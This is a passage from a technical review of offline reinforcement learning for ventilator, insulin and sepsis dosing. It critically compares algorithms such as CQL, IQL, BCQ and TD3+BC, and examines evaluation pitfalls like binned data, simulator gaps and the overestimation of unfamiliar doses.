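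The discount factor also raises doubts about what DeepVent learned. It was 0.75 per window, so in a 72-hour episode the final reward counts for less than 1% of its full value at the first decision. Survival could therefore change the value of an early setting by at most 0.015. With α = 0.1, the penalty would probably outweigh that, and early recommendations would depend mostly on clinicians' habits and the APACHE II reward. The reported values would be impossible with this discount factor over 72 hours, so the evaluation presumably used one closer to 1.

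Kondrup and colleagues compared DeepVent with double DQN, which uses two networks to reduce overestimation but has no penalty on rare actions. They show the recommended settings in bar charts, without percentages:

| Setting | Usual practice | DeepVent | Double DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEEP (cmH₂O) | Often starts at 5 | Mostly 0–5 | Spread over all ranges, up to 15 |
| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | 4–8 | Mostly 5–7.5 | Often above 15 |
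| Oxygen fraction | Many at 35–50% or above 55% | Much the same | Many in ranges physicians rarely used |

Double DQN's tidal volumes would be dangerous for almost anyone, so the penalty prevented a serious failure. DeepVent's settings are harder to judge because these charts do not show which patients got which setting. A PEEP of 5 is safe for many patients, but someone with badly damaged lungs may need much more.

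No return can exceed 1 here, but double DQN's average value estimate did, and it rose further in unusual patients. DeepVent's stayed below 1 and hardly changed in those patients. Kondrup and colleagues conclude that double DQN overestimates the value of unfamiliar treatments and that DeepVent seems not to. However, these estimates came from FQE, not from the two policies' own critics, so they show that FQE can assign impossible values to a policy with unusual settings. DeepVent's estimate of 0.743 is possible, but it could still be too high.

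A quarter of patients were classed as unusual because they had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. The estimates for these patients were stable, which is reassuring, but this doesn't establish that estimates for unusual doses are also stable.

Double DQN performed well in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026), which compared seven offline algorithms in a simulated patient environment. It was among those that met guidelines for taking patients off the ventilator better than physicians' policies did. This result depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the effects of unusual settings. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a transformer to CQL so that the policy can use the patient's history. It also relies on simulation,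 testing the policy on a digital twin, a computer model of a patient.

### When most patients get the same treatment

A strong penalty on rare treatments favours the most common one, even when clinicians choose it too often. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* examines this problem, called action imbalance, in records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore.

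At each visit, the doctor chose one of 13 options, such as raising a dose or adding a type of drug. Doctors most often changed nothing, at 64% of visits, and chose the rarest option at 0.01%. When long-term blood sugar was above target, they changed nothing at 51% of visits. Some of those decisions were surely right, but the paper suggests that short consultations and lack of expertise may explain others.

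With α = 1, CQL matched the doctors' decisions at 62.5% of visits. A rule of never changing treatment would have matched them at 64%. CQL intensified treatment at 38% of the visits where blood sugar was above target, compared with 40% for the doctors.

The proposed remedy is to resample the records before training, so that common treatments appear less often and rare ones more often. In the three-band example, if we keep 33 of the 60 low-dose patients, 33 of the 38 middle-dose patients and both high-dose patients, the low and middle bands become equally common, so the penalty is the same for both. Even at α = 5, the policy chooses the middle band, because that band has the higher estimated value.

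Resampling can also go too far. If we copy the two high-dose patients until all three bands are equally common, μ/β is 1 for every band and the penalty disappears. The policy then chooses the high band again, based on the same two patients. In the diabetes data, the strongest form of resampling made one treatment 776 times more frequent than in the original records.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Intensified when above target | Estimated value (WIS) |
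| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | – | 40% | −6.7 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 38% | 3.7 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 58% | 5.5 |
| CQL, fewer common cases | 43.6% | 74% | 5.1 |
| CQL, equal numbers of each treatment | 41.3% | 76% | 5.7 |
| Double DQN | 1.5% | 98% | −3.1 |

The paper concludes that resampling works better than adjusting α. Its figures give little support for this, because lowering α to 0.1 gave an estimated value within the margin of error of the best resampled policy. Intensifying more often is also not always better, since double DQN intensified almost every time.

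Resampling also made the policy less safe. Guidelines in the study ruled out starting sulphonylureas, a class of drugs that lower blood sugar, in patients over 70. Ordinary CQL complied 98.7% of the time, while the policy trained on equal numbers of each treatment complied 93.1% of the time, no better than double DQN. A filter based on guidelines can block these known mistakes but not harmful choices that no guideline mentions.

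In sepsis, the same remedy made the policy recommend the highest doses of fluids and vasopressors more often. Confounding by indication is probably strongest at those doses.

In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) address excessive caution by calculating the critic's target from the rewards of several recorded steps instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour in the data. Their method consistently beat single-step methods on standard robot benchmarks.

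### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded doses during training, so it has no need to penalise them. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how well a patient in state s can do with the doses clinicians gave. The critic's target becomes

y = r + γV(s′)

IQL uses a state value, V, where DDPG would use the value of the actor's next dose. It learns V only from the critic's values for recorded doses. With a typical setting, an error counts four times as much when the recorded dose's value is above V as when it is below, which pulls V towards the values of the better recorded doses.

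In the three-band example, the average value of the recorded doses is 0.65. Weighting errors above V four times as much as errors below it gives V = 0.82. Ordinary Q-learning would use 1.40, the inflated value of the high band. If errors above V counted 99 times as much, V would rise to 1.15, mostly because of the two lucky patients. IQL therefore excludes doses that nobody received, but it can still overvalue doses that very few patients received.

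The policy then imitates the recorded doses, giving more weight to those whose value is above V. This works directly with continuous doses. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used IQL to set the flow rate in dialysis anywhere from 0 to 60 ml/kg/h, but sorted ventilator settings into 18 combinations and used BCQ for those. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) lowers the reward for a recorded case more the further the case lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data.

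### IntelliLung: continuous settings and a choice of mode

Some ventilator settings are also choices between distinct modes, such as whether staff fix the volume or the pressure of each breath. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies for this choice together with five continuous settings: oxygen fraction, tidal volume, PEEP, breathing rate and driving pressure. They used 1.25 million hours of ventilation data from 12,572 patients in three US and European databases.

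The first approach sorted every ventilator setting into bins and used CQL. Clinicians chose the bins, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of these occurred in the data, so the researchers removed the rest. This rules out combinations that no patient received, but not ones that are out of distribution for a particular patient.

In each state, the critic estimates a value for every bin of every setting and adds up the six that apply, instead of estimating 1,870 separate values. This makes good use of limited data, but a sum cannot represent interactions between settings, such as a small tidal volume that is dangerous only when the oxygen fraction is also low.

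The other two policies choose continuous values for the five settings and select the mode separately. One is a version of IQL. The other, EDAC, trains several critics and lowers the estimated value of settings on which they disagree.

Yousuf and colleagues scored each policy with FQE and a measure of coverage. To measure coverage, they trained a network on the recorded pairs of patient state and settings, then computed the average log-likelihood of the pairs each policy would produce. A lower average means the policy's settings are less typical for those patients.

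| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL with bins | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The policies with higher estimated values also chose less familiar settings. A better policy might well have to depart further from usual practice, but overestimation would produce the same ranking. FQE cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it becomes less reliable as the settings become less familiar. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians are most likely to adopt the IQL policy, which stays closest to what they already do.

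The coverage measure also revealed a weakness in the kind of chart used for DeepVent. A policy can use each tidal volume about as often as clinicians do and still give it to the wrong patients. Plotted over all patients, a trained policy's tidal volumes looked similar to clinicians', but the coverage for tidal volume, which takes each patient's state and other settings into account, was −12 for IQL and −168 for EDAC.

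### Turning bins back into settings

To measure what happens when a recommended bin becomes an exact setting, Yousuf and colleagues took the IQL policy's settings, sorted them into bins, and converted the bins back into numbers in four ways:

| Conversion | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| None (original settings) | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −36 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262 |
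| Average of the bin | −619 |
| Any value in the bin, with equal probability | −2,453 |

Staff probably favour certain values and combine them in certain ways. Suppose an oxygen bin runs from 35% to 50% and nearly everyone in it gets 40% or 50%. The average might be 44%, which hardly anyone received. Converting each setting's bin to a number separately can also produce combinations that never occurred, even if each number is common by itself.

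These coverage figures probably exaggerate the danger to patients, since 44% oxygen is unlikely to have a very different effect from 40%, and a clinician who knows the patient would choose more sensibly than a random draw. The damage to evaluation is clearer, because FQE either greatly overestimated the policy's value or diverged for every conversion except the one that used the most common value.

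CQL's poor coverage in the earlier comparison (−28.53) may reflect the conversion more than its choice of bins. Its bins also had to be converted to numbers, using the most common value, and that step alone lowered IQL's coverage to −36.

### VentPilot and ventilator-free days

Yousuf and colleagues based their reward partly on ventilator-free days, roughly the number of days in the first month that a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. They argue that survival alone is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends heavily on the underlying disease. Ventilator-free days are also the main outcome reported for VentPilot, a newer system that learns from patient records and intensive care doctors' preferences.

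Lee and colleagues published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, describes the study. Of the 4,296 adults included, the researchers developed the system on 3,002 and tested it on 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

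Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. It is encouraging that the difference went in the same direction at a second hospital in another country, since most of the systems described so far have not been tested this way. However, the Seoul group, which showed the larger difference, was much smaller.

However, nobody treated these patients according to VentPilot's advice, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one for heparin. Nonalgorithmic points out that the doctor and the system may agree more often on patients who were easier to manage. Someone whose lungs are recovering needs little oxygen and pressure, so the doctor and the system will probably both choose low settings. That patient will also come off the ventilator sooner.

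Differences of this size can arise even if the advice has no benefit. Suppose patients with milder illness average 22 ventilator-free days and those with severe illness average 10, whatever settings they get. If 70% of the patients whose care resembled the advice had milder illness, compared with 40% of the others, the two groups would average 18.4 and 14.8 days, a difference of 3.6.

The researchers weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, but weighting corrects only for recorded differences in severity. VentPilot also scored better than the clinicians under FQE, which has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and effect on patients.

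## Insulin in simulated patients: where a policy's true effect can be measured

None of the ventilator studies treated patients with the learned policy, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with actual results. For insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, researchers can come closer to this comparison by training a policy on logged data alone, running it on simulated patients, and checking whether it does as well as predicted.

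### The UVA/Padova simulator

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that delivers a background dose around the clock and an extra dose at each meal. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts the background dose. Too much insulin can lower glucose to a life-threatening level, while years of high glucose damage blood vessels.

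The universities of Virginia and Padova developed a simulator for testing these algorithms. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor with realistic errors, the controller being tested, and a pump. The virtual patient is a set of equations for how food passes through the stomach and gut and how insulin acts on glucose. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the developers created 300 virtual patients by drawing the equations' parameters from distributions that describe people with the disease.

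In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. Kovatchev (2019), one of its developers, writes that the acceptance covers the body's use of glucose and insulin, sensor performance, and insulin delivery under the skin. The simulator does not replace trials in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients, and that it is useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs.

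The simulator is still a better test than the neural network that Eghbali and colleagues fitted to records of sedated patients. The simulator's equations make insulin lower glucose, and the result of an unusual dose does not depend on whether any record contains that dose.

### Three constrained methods against a standard controller

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, trained BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on data from 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). A PID controller, a type that many commercial systems use, generated the data. It sets the background dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the sum of past gaps, and the latest change in glucose.

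The researchers tuned the controller for each patient. To vary the data, they added slowly drifting noise to its doses and a 10% error to the estimated carbohydrate in meals. Each patient supplied 100,000 readings, taken every three minutes over 208 days. The researchers trained each policy on one patient's data, then ran it on the same patient for ten days at a time.

The policies set only the background dose, while a standard formula sets the dose for meals. Their state includes four hours of glucose readings and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate are still active, so they account for recent doses, unlike the heparin policy of Lim and colleagues.

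The reward is the negative of a risk score for the current glucose g, in mg/dl:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The risk is close to zero at 140 and rises much faster below that than above it. A reading of 70, at the bottom of the target range, has a risk of 25, the same as a reading of 280. At 180, the top of the range, the risk is only 3.5.

| Policy | Time in range (70–180 mg/dl) | Time below 70 mg/dl |
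| --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| Soft actor-critic, trained online | 34.9% | 4.1% |

TD3+BC kept glucose in range for 3.7 percentage points more of the time than the controller did, or about 53 minutes more a day, with slightly less time at low glucose. BCQ increased time in range by about as much but more than doubled the time at low glucose. In adolescents, that time rose from 0.1% to 1.6%, which is still within the recommended limit of 4%.

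CQL did worse than the controller on time in range because its patients' glucose was above 180 for 44% of the time, compared with 38% under the controller. It still earned a slightly better reward because the risk score penalises moderately high glucose only lightly.

Emerson and colleagues kept the algorithms' published settings because tuning them would have meant running trial versions on patients. This makes the test more realistic and suggests that TD3+BC's default penalty, which was chosen on simulated robots, can work for at least one drug.

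Some of the improvement may have come from better information. Unlike the PID controller, the policies received an estimate of active carbohydrate, which helps predict a rise in glucose. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not train a policy only to imitate the controller, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning from the rewards.

The soft actor-critic agent could try doses during training, but 13.3% of its test runs ended with glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dl. Emerson and colleagues tested the last version of each agent. Earlier studies reported better results for similar agents, but they tested versions throughout training and kept the best, which would be hard to justify with a real patient. Trying doses therefore corrects an agent's errors only if its learning is also stable.

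### Less data and worse data

TD3+BC needed about 50,000 readings, or 100 days of data, to beat the controller. With 10,000 readings, or three weeks of data, its time in range was poor. A hospital patient on insulin for a few days would supply far fewer readings, so a hospital policy has to learn from other patients' records.

The researchers also generated data with worse controllers, using the settings that ranked 10th and 20th in their tuning. TD3+BC achieved the improvement on mediocre practice that researchers hope for when it learned from the 20th-ranked controller. Simulated patients spent 3.9 percentage points more time in range and 4.7 points less time with low glucose than they did under that controller.

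But the policy was still much worse than the one trained on the best controller's data. Its patients spent 13.2 percentage points less time in range and 8.1 points more time with low glucose. Their glucose was therefore low at least 8% of the time, twice the recommended limit, which shows that a policy can be unsafe even when it clearly improves on the care in its data.

Missing readings also reduced TD3+BC's time in range, by as much as 7.3 points when the sensor failed once or twice a day for up to half an hour, though TD3+BC still outperformed the controller. The researchers had filled each gap with the target glucose value to stop the controller from giving large doses without a reading. The policy could not distinguish these values from real measurements. Hospital data have the same problem when researchers carry old test results forward.

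When meals came at exactly the same times every day, TD3+BC improved time in range by 6.4 points but increased time spent low by 0.2 points. Emerson and colleagues suggest that these data varied too little to learn from.

### A simulated trial with irregular decisions

The controller in that study acted every three minutes, whereas clinicians act at irregular times. Most researchers handle this by binning the data, summarising it in windows of equal length. Frost, Vaidya and Harris, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data to regular intervals. They then used the UVA/Padova simulator to test how resampling affects a policy.

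In place of a clinician, the researchers used an agent trained online with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. They picked a version that achieved 70–80% of its best performance, which left room for improvement. Each time the agent set the background infusion rate, it had to wait a random time between ten minutes and two hours before it could change it. The agent treated 18 virtual patients, producing a dataset of 10 million transitions.

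Frost and colleagues prepared several versions of this dataset. The raw version keeps each decision and its actual duration. The interpolated version treats every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour becomes six decisions. The binned versions average the glucose readings and insulin rates over two or four hours and add up the rewards.

With raw data, the critic discounts rewards by elapsed time, using a factor of 0.99 for every ten minutes. Frost and Harris also discounted rewards by elapsed time in their insulin data.

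The researchers trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and CQL on each version, with 50 random seeds each. They ran the resulting policies on six patients who had played no part in training, and compared the results with predictions from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE):

| Training data | Result in simulated patients | FQE prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | IQL and CQL did much better than the stand-in clinician | Fairly accurate |
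| Interpolated | Only IQL did better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | No algorithm did better | Far too high |
| Four-hour bins | Every algorithm did worse, and up to 60% worse than with raw data | Far too high |

For the binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital with only those predictions might have begun a trial of a policy that was worse than its own staff's dosing. The evaluation failed because FQE learned from the same binned data as the policies, so it learned the same mistakes.

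Policies trained on interpolated data still did poorly when the simulator let them change the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors build up. If a two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, the policy has twelve chances to reach a state it has not learned about.

The versions also discount rewards differently. The researchers applied the factor of 0.99 once per bin, so a reward a day later keeps 94% of its value with four-hour bins, compared with 24% in the raw data. This probably does not explain the failure, because behaviour cloning, which uses no discounting, also did very badly on binned data. Almost all of its test runs ended early with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dl.

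FQE's accuracy on raw data is encouraging, but the test conditions were about as favourable as possible, with two advantages that hospital records lack. The dataset was more than 25 times the size of Frost and Harris's insulin dataset. The stand-in clinician also chose doses using only the kinds of information in the dataset, so there were no hidden reasons for a dose that could cause confounding by indication.

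The random waiting times are also unrealistic. Nurses tend to check an unstable patient sooner, so in real records the length of the interval is related to the patient's condition. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to more complex clinical settings.

### How binning reverses cause and effect

The earlier sepsis example showed what goes wrong when researchers pair a dose with measurements taken after it. The usual remedy, which Frost and colleagues used, is to pair each window's dose with the average measurements from the previous window. But this creates a different error when a nurse reacts quickly.

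Suppose a patient's glucose averages 140 mg/dl from eight o'clock to midnight, with insulin running at 2 units an hour. At one o'clock it is 250, and 14 minutes later the nurse raises the rate to 6 units. Readings of 210 and 160 follow before four o'clock. With four-hour bins, the transition looks like this:

| Part of the transition | Value |
| --- | --- |
| State: average glucose, 20:00–00:00 | 140 mg/dl |
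| Action: average insulin rate, 00:00–04:00 | 4.8 units an hour |
| Next state: average glucose, 00:00–04:00 | 207 mg/dl |

An algorithm trained on this transition would learn that the nurse gave a lot of insulin at a normal glucose level, and that glucose then rose. The reading of 250 prompted the increase in insulin, but here it appears as the result. The rate of 4.8 is also wrong, because the pump never ran at that rate.

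To see how common such reversals are, Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who had received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases where a nurse raised the rate after a high glucose result, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 where a nurse lowered the rate or stopped the insulin after a low result, typically 8 minutes later. In more than 70% of these cases, the result and the response fell into the same window, which reverses their order. The share grew as the windows got wider.

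This is expected from the timing alone. If a nurse always responds 14 minutes after a result, and results arrive at random times, the result and the response fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Shorter windows reduce the problem, but even one-hour windows leave most quick responses reversed.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A patient with readings of 60 and 200 has an average of 130, well within the target range, so the policy has no low reading to learn from.

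This is a serious problem for methods that keep a policy close to the data. Suppose thousands of transitions in the binned dataset pair a normal glucose level with a high insulin rate that nurses did not give to such patients. That rate would then lie within the dataset's support. Even when working as intended, BCQ's generative model would generate it, TD3+BC's penalty would pull the policy towards it, and CQL would not specifically lower its value.

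Behaviour cloning stays closest to the recorded doses, yet in the simulated trial it was the method most likely to end in extreme glucose levels. Researchers who report that a policy rarely leaves the support of the data therefore also need to show that their preprocessing kept the doses, the measurements and their order intact.

### Guarding CQL in MedGym

Few treatments have simulators as well tested as UVA/Padova. For *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They combined simple equations for how organs affect one another with a neural network that corrects the equations to fit one patient's record. The policy sets continuous amounts of oxygen, vasopressor and fluid.

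For the offline tests, an agent trained online on each simulated patient generated the data, with a little noise added to its doses. The researchers compared DQN, CQL and guarded CQL, which adds a second penalty for combinations of state and dose far from the centre of the dataset. They trained each algorithm either on the test patient's own simulated data or on data from 100 other patients, then ran it on ten test patients for 96 hours. The scores are a version of SOFA without the blood-clotting component, and lower is better:

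| Algorithm | Final score, own data | Final score, other patients' data | Time with safe lactate, own / others' data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 7.81 | 9.34 | 84% / 79% |
| CQL | 6.55 | 6.98 | 99% / 84% |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.06 | 99.9% / 90% |

The agent that generated the data scored 5.16, and none of the offline policies matched it. Both versions of CQL did better than DQN. On patients' own data, policies did better the closer their choices were to the recorded ones, with guarded CQL closest and DQN furthest. But the data came from an unusually good agent, so staying close to it was bound to help. The ranking could be different with records of poor care.

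The guard's advantage over plain CQL mostly disappears when the data come from other patients, at least on the SOFA score. This case is more realistic, since a hospital has no simulated history of a new patient under an expert agent. The difference in time with safe lactate (90% versus 84%) is small given how much the ten patients varied.

The guard's measure of support also has a weakness. It penalises any combination of patient state and dose that is more than half as far from the dataset's centre as the farthest recorded combination. Suppose that in otherwise identical patients, half the recorded doses are 8 units and half are 14. The centre is 11 and the limit is 1.5 units away, so the guard penalises both recorded doses but not 11, which nobody received. It could also penalise every dose for an unusually ill patient, whose state is already far from the centre.

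The simulated patients are a bigger limitation. The sepsis model's six variables do not include blood pressure, even though clinicians give vasopressors to raise it. In the model's equations, vasopressors only raise lactate and reduce urine output, so any benefit has to come from the neural correction. The reward also penalises vasopressor use. A policy could therefore score well in part by withholding a drug that real patients need. A second version of the benchmark, for patients with acute low blood pressure, does include blood pressure.

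Wang and colleagues state that their simulator, MedGym, cannot establish what untried treatments would do, and that checking it against more hospital records would not solve this. Researchers can use it to compare algorithms under identical conditions, but the effects they measure are true only within the simulator's model.

### What the virtual diabetes patients leave out

The UVA/Padova equations have a stronger basis, but they too have gaps. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated low glucose, a harm that a dosing policy must avoid. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 version with a better model of insulin's action at low glucose and of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

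Neither version changes a patient's sensitivity to insulin over the day, so the same meal has the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added this variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. Emerson and colleagues and Frost and colleagues both cited the 2013 version and used an open-source implementation with 30 simulated patients. A policy that learns a fixed response to meals may therefore look more reliable in their tests than it would be in daily life.

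Exercise is missing too, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out, and Emerson and colleagues add stress and illness. These gaps matter even more in hospital, where infection, steroids and interrupted feeding can change a patient's need for insulin within hours. A policy could do well in every virtual patient without being exposed to the conditions in which a hospital would use it.

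## Policies that cannot prescribe outside a bounded dose range

Soft actor-critic and many related algorithms output a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over doses and draw the dose from it at random. A Gaussian gives every dose, however large, some probability. If the mean is 14 units and the standard deviation is 2, about one recommendation in 740 exceeds 20 units. If the policy draws a new dose every hour, about 9% of patients would get at least one such dose within three days.

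Clipping the distribution at 20 units creates another problem, because every draw above the limit becomes a dose of exactly 20. With a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, this would happen to 31% of draws. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025) shows this effect in a simulated running robot, where a clipped Gaussian policy concentrated probability at the boundary.

Some researchers have instead designed policies that give zero probability to doses outside a limited range. These designs differ most importantly in whether the range comes from the critic's estimates or from the doses clinicians gave.

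### A range of near-best doses

Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, derive the range from the estimates. The usual Bellman equation for the best policy takes the highest Q-value in each state. They replace that maximum with

V(s) = max over π of [ average Q(s, a) under π + μ(1 − ∫ π(a | s)² da) ]

The integral is large when the policy concentrates on a few doses, so the added term rewards spreading them out. The smoothing parameter μ sets the size of that reward. The solution is

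π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − c) / 2μ where Q(s, a) > c, and 0 everywhere else

The cut-off c is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On a graph of Q-values against dose, c is a horizontal line, placed so that the area between the line and the part of the curve above it equals 2μ.

If the Q-value is a parabola with its peak at dose m and curvature α₁, it falls by α₁(a − m)² away from the peak. A range of half-width w then encloses an area of (4/3)α₁w³. Setting this equal to 2μ gives

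w³ = 3μ / (2α₁)

The true curve in the three-dose example peaks at 14 units and has α₁ = 1/36. With μ = 0.5, w is 3 and the policy chooses between 11 and 17 units. With μ = 0.05, the range is about 12.6 to 15.4 units, and every dose in it has a true value of at least 0.94 out of 1. As with the penalty in conservative Q-learning, the right μ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would shrink the range to about a fifth of its width.

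Li and colleagues use a critic that is always a parabola in the dose, with coefficients that depend on the patient's state. This critic can produce only one dose range, although the general equations allow several separate ones.

### Simulations and the Ohio diabetes records

Li and colleagues tested quasi-optimal learning in four simulated environments, training on 25 or 50 simulated patients with 24 or 36 decisions each. They then ran the learned policies in the simulator. Over 50 repetitions, quasi-optimal learning achieved higher returns than DDPG, soft actor-critic, BEAR, conservative Q-learning and three other methods. Its returns were still higher when the training data grew to 10,000 decisions.

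However, the simulator drew the training doses evenly from a wide range, whatever the patient's state. The paper's proofs also assume that clinicians had some chance of giving every dose in every state. A critic trained on such data hardly has to extrapolate, so the simulations provide little evidence about doses that clinicians avoid. In two of the four environments, the reward formula is also quadratic in the dose, which suits a parabolic critic.

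The real data came from eight weeks of records for each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers trained a separate insulin policy for each person on 10 or 20 randomly chosen days. The state contained glucose, carbohydrate intake, and either movement or heart rate, but no earlier insulin doses.

Quasi-optimal learning had the highest estimated improvement over the recorded treatment for 9 of the 12 people. Nobody received the recommended doses, so these improvements were estimated with fitted value functions. Plain DDPG also appeared to improve on the recorded treatment for all 12 people, and it scored slightly higher than quasi-optimal learning for one of them. DDPG scored this well on only a few weeks of fixed data, so the measure is not a demanding test.

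Li and colleagues also examined moments after which glucose left the range of 80 to 140 mg/dl. They used a model fitted to the same records to predict glucose after each policy's dose. Predicted glucose was in range 82.2% of the time with quasi-optimal learning, 67.3% with a method that models the whole distribution of returns, and 44.6% with soft actor-critic. All three figures are probably too high, because glucose left the range partly by chance in some of these cases, and a new draw from the model would often be closer to the range even with the original dose.

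For one glucose reading of 217 mg/dl, the policy could choose a dose from 3.15 to 6.19, a nearly twofold range. The researchers consider this range suitably moderate. But whether the upper end is safe depends on how much insulin is still active from earlier doses, which the policy has no information about.

### A wrong critic moves the whole range

A narrow range can look cautious even when it is far from any dose clinicians have tried. Suppose the critic fits a parabola to the three recorded doses, but by chance the patients who got 11 units have an average outcome of 0.60 instead of 0.75. The fitted curve now peaks at 18.5 units instead of 14. With μ = 0.05, the policy chooses between 16.6 and 20.4 units, so it can no longer prescribe any dose that clinicians gave, including the best one. Lowering μ to 0.005 narrows the range to 17.6–19.4 units but makes it no safer.

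The width of the range depends only on μ and the curvature, not on the amount of evidence, so 50 patients would produce the same range as 50,000 if the fitted curve were the same. Li and colleagues chose the μ that gave the highest estimated value after subtracting a correction for μ itself, so the choice relies on the same critic.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the method also needs hand-designed functions of the patient's state, which they replaced with neural networks. This creates a problem because many offline algorithms train a policy by increasing the log-probability it gives to recorded doses, which is minus infinity for any dose outside the policy's range.

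They train two policies. A "fat" policy, which gives every dose some probability, imitates the recorded doses, with more weight on those with high Q-values. A "thin" policy then copies the centre of that distribution and drops the tails. In the hardest of the four simulated environments, the thin policy scored higher than implicit Q-learning and the other baselines. Because the fat policy learns by imitation, the final dose range should stay closer to recorded practice than a range based on Q-values alone. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and takes the policy's bounds from a generative model of the recorded actions.

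### Common doses in uncommon combinations

With several drugs or settings, a separate range for each one is not enough. Suppose 100 similar patients are on ventilators. Half get breaths of 6 ml/kg at 24 breaths a minute, and half get 8 ml/kg at 18 breaths a minute. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because both choices move the same amount of air:

| Breath size (ml/kg) | Breaths per minute | Air per minute (ml/kg) | Patients |
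| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 24 | 144 | 50 |
| 8 | 18 | 144 | 50 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 108 | 0 |

Half the patients received each of the four individual settings, so a check on one setting at a time would accept all four rows, even though nobody received the last two combinations. One of those combinations moves a third more air than usual, and the other moves a quarter less.

To detect such gaps, a method has to estimate how common the whole combination is. The generalised propensity score measures this as the probability density of a dose, or a combination of doses, among patients in a given state. It is the behaviour policy β for continuous doses. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that work on continuous treatments may not specifically address missing overlap, and that most of it smooths estimates across neighbouring doses.

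### Restricting the policy to well-covered combinations

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations*, use the score as a limit. Their method has three parts:

1. A dose-response network predicts the outcome from the patient's state and the full combination of doses. Its final layers change smoothly with all the doses together, so it can represent interactions between drugs.
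2. A normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, estimates the generalised propensity score f(a | s).
3. A policy network learns to choose the combination with the best predicted outcome, subject to f(π(s) | s) ≥ ε for every patient.

During training, each patient has a penalty weight that grows as long as the recommended combination is below the threshold ε. The researchers set ε so that 95% of the combinations in the training data meet it.

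This ε is the same density for every patient, whereas discrete BCQ sets its threshold relative to the most common dose for the same patient. If clinicians disagree widely about how to treat some kind of patient, the density may be below ε at every dose, so the policy has none it can prescribe. Like BCQ's threshold, the score doesn't reflect how many similar patients are in the records. It can be high for a patient unlike almost anyone else in them if the flow wrongly predicts that clinicians would choose from a narrow range of doses.

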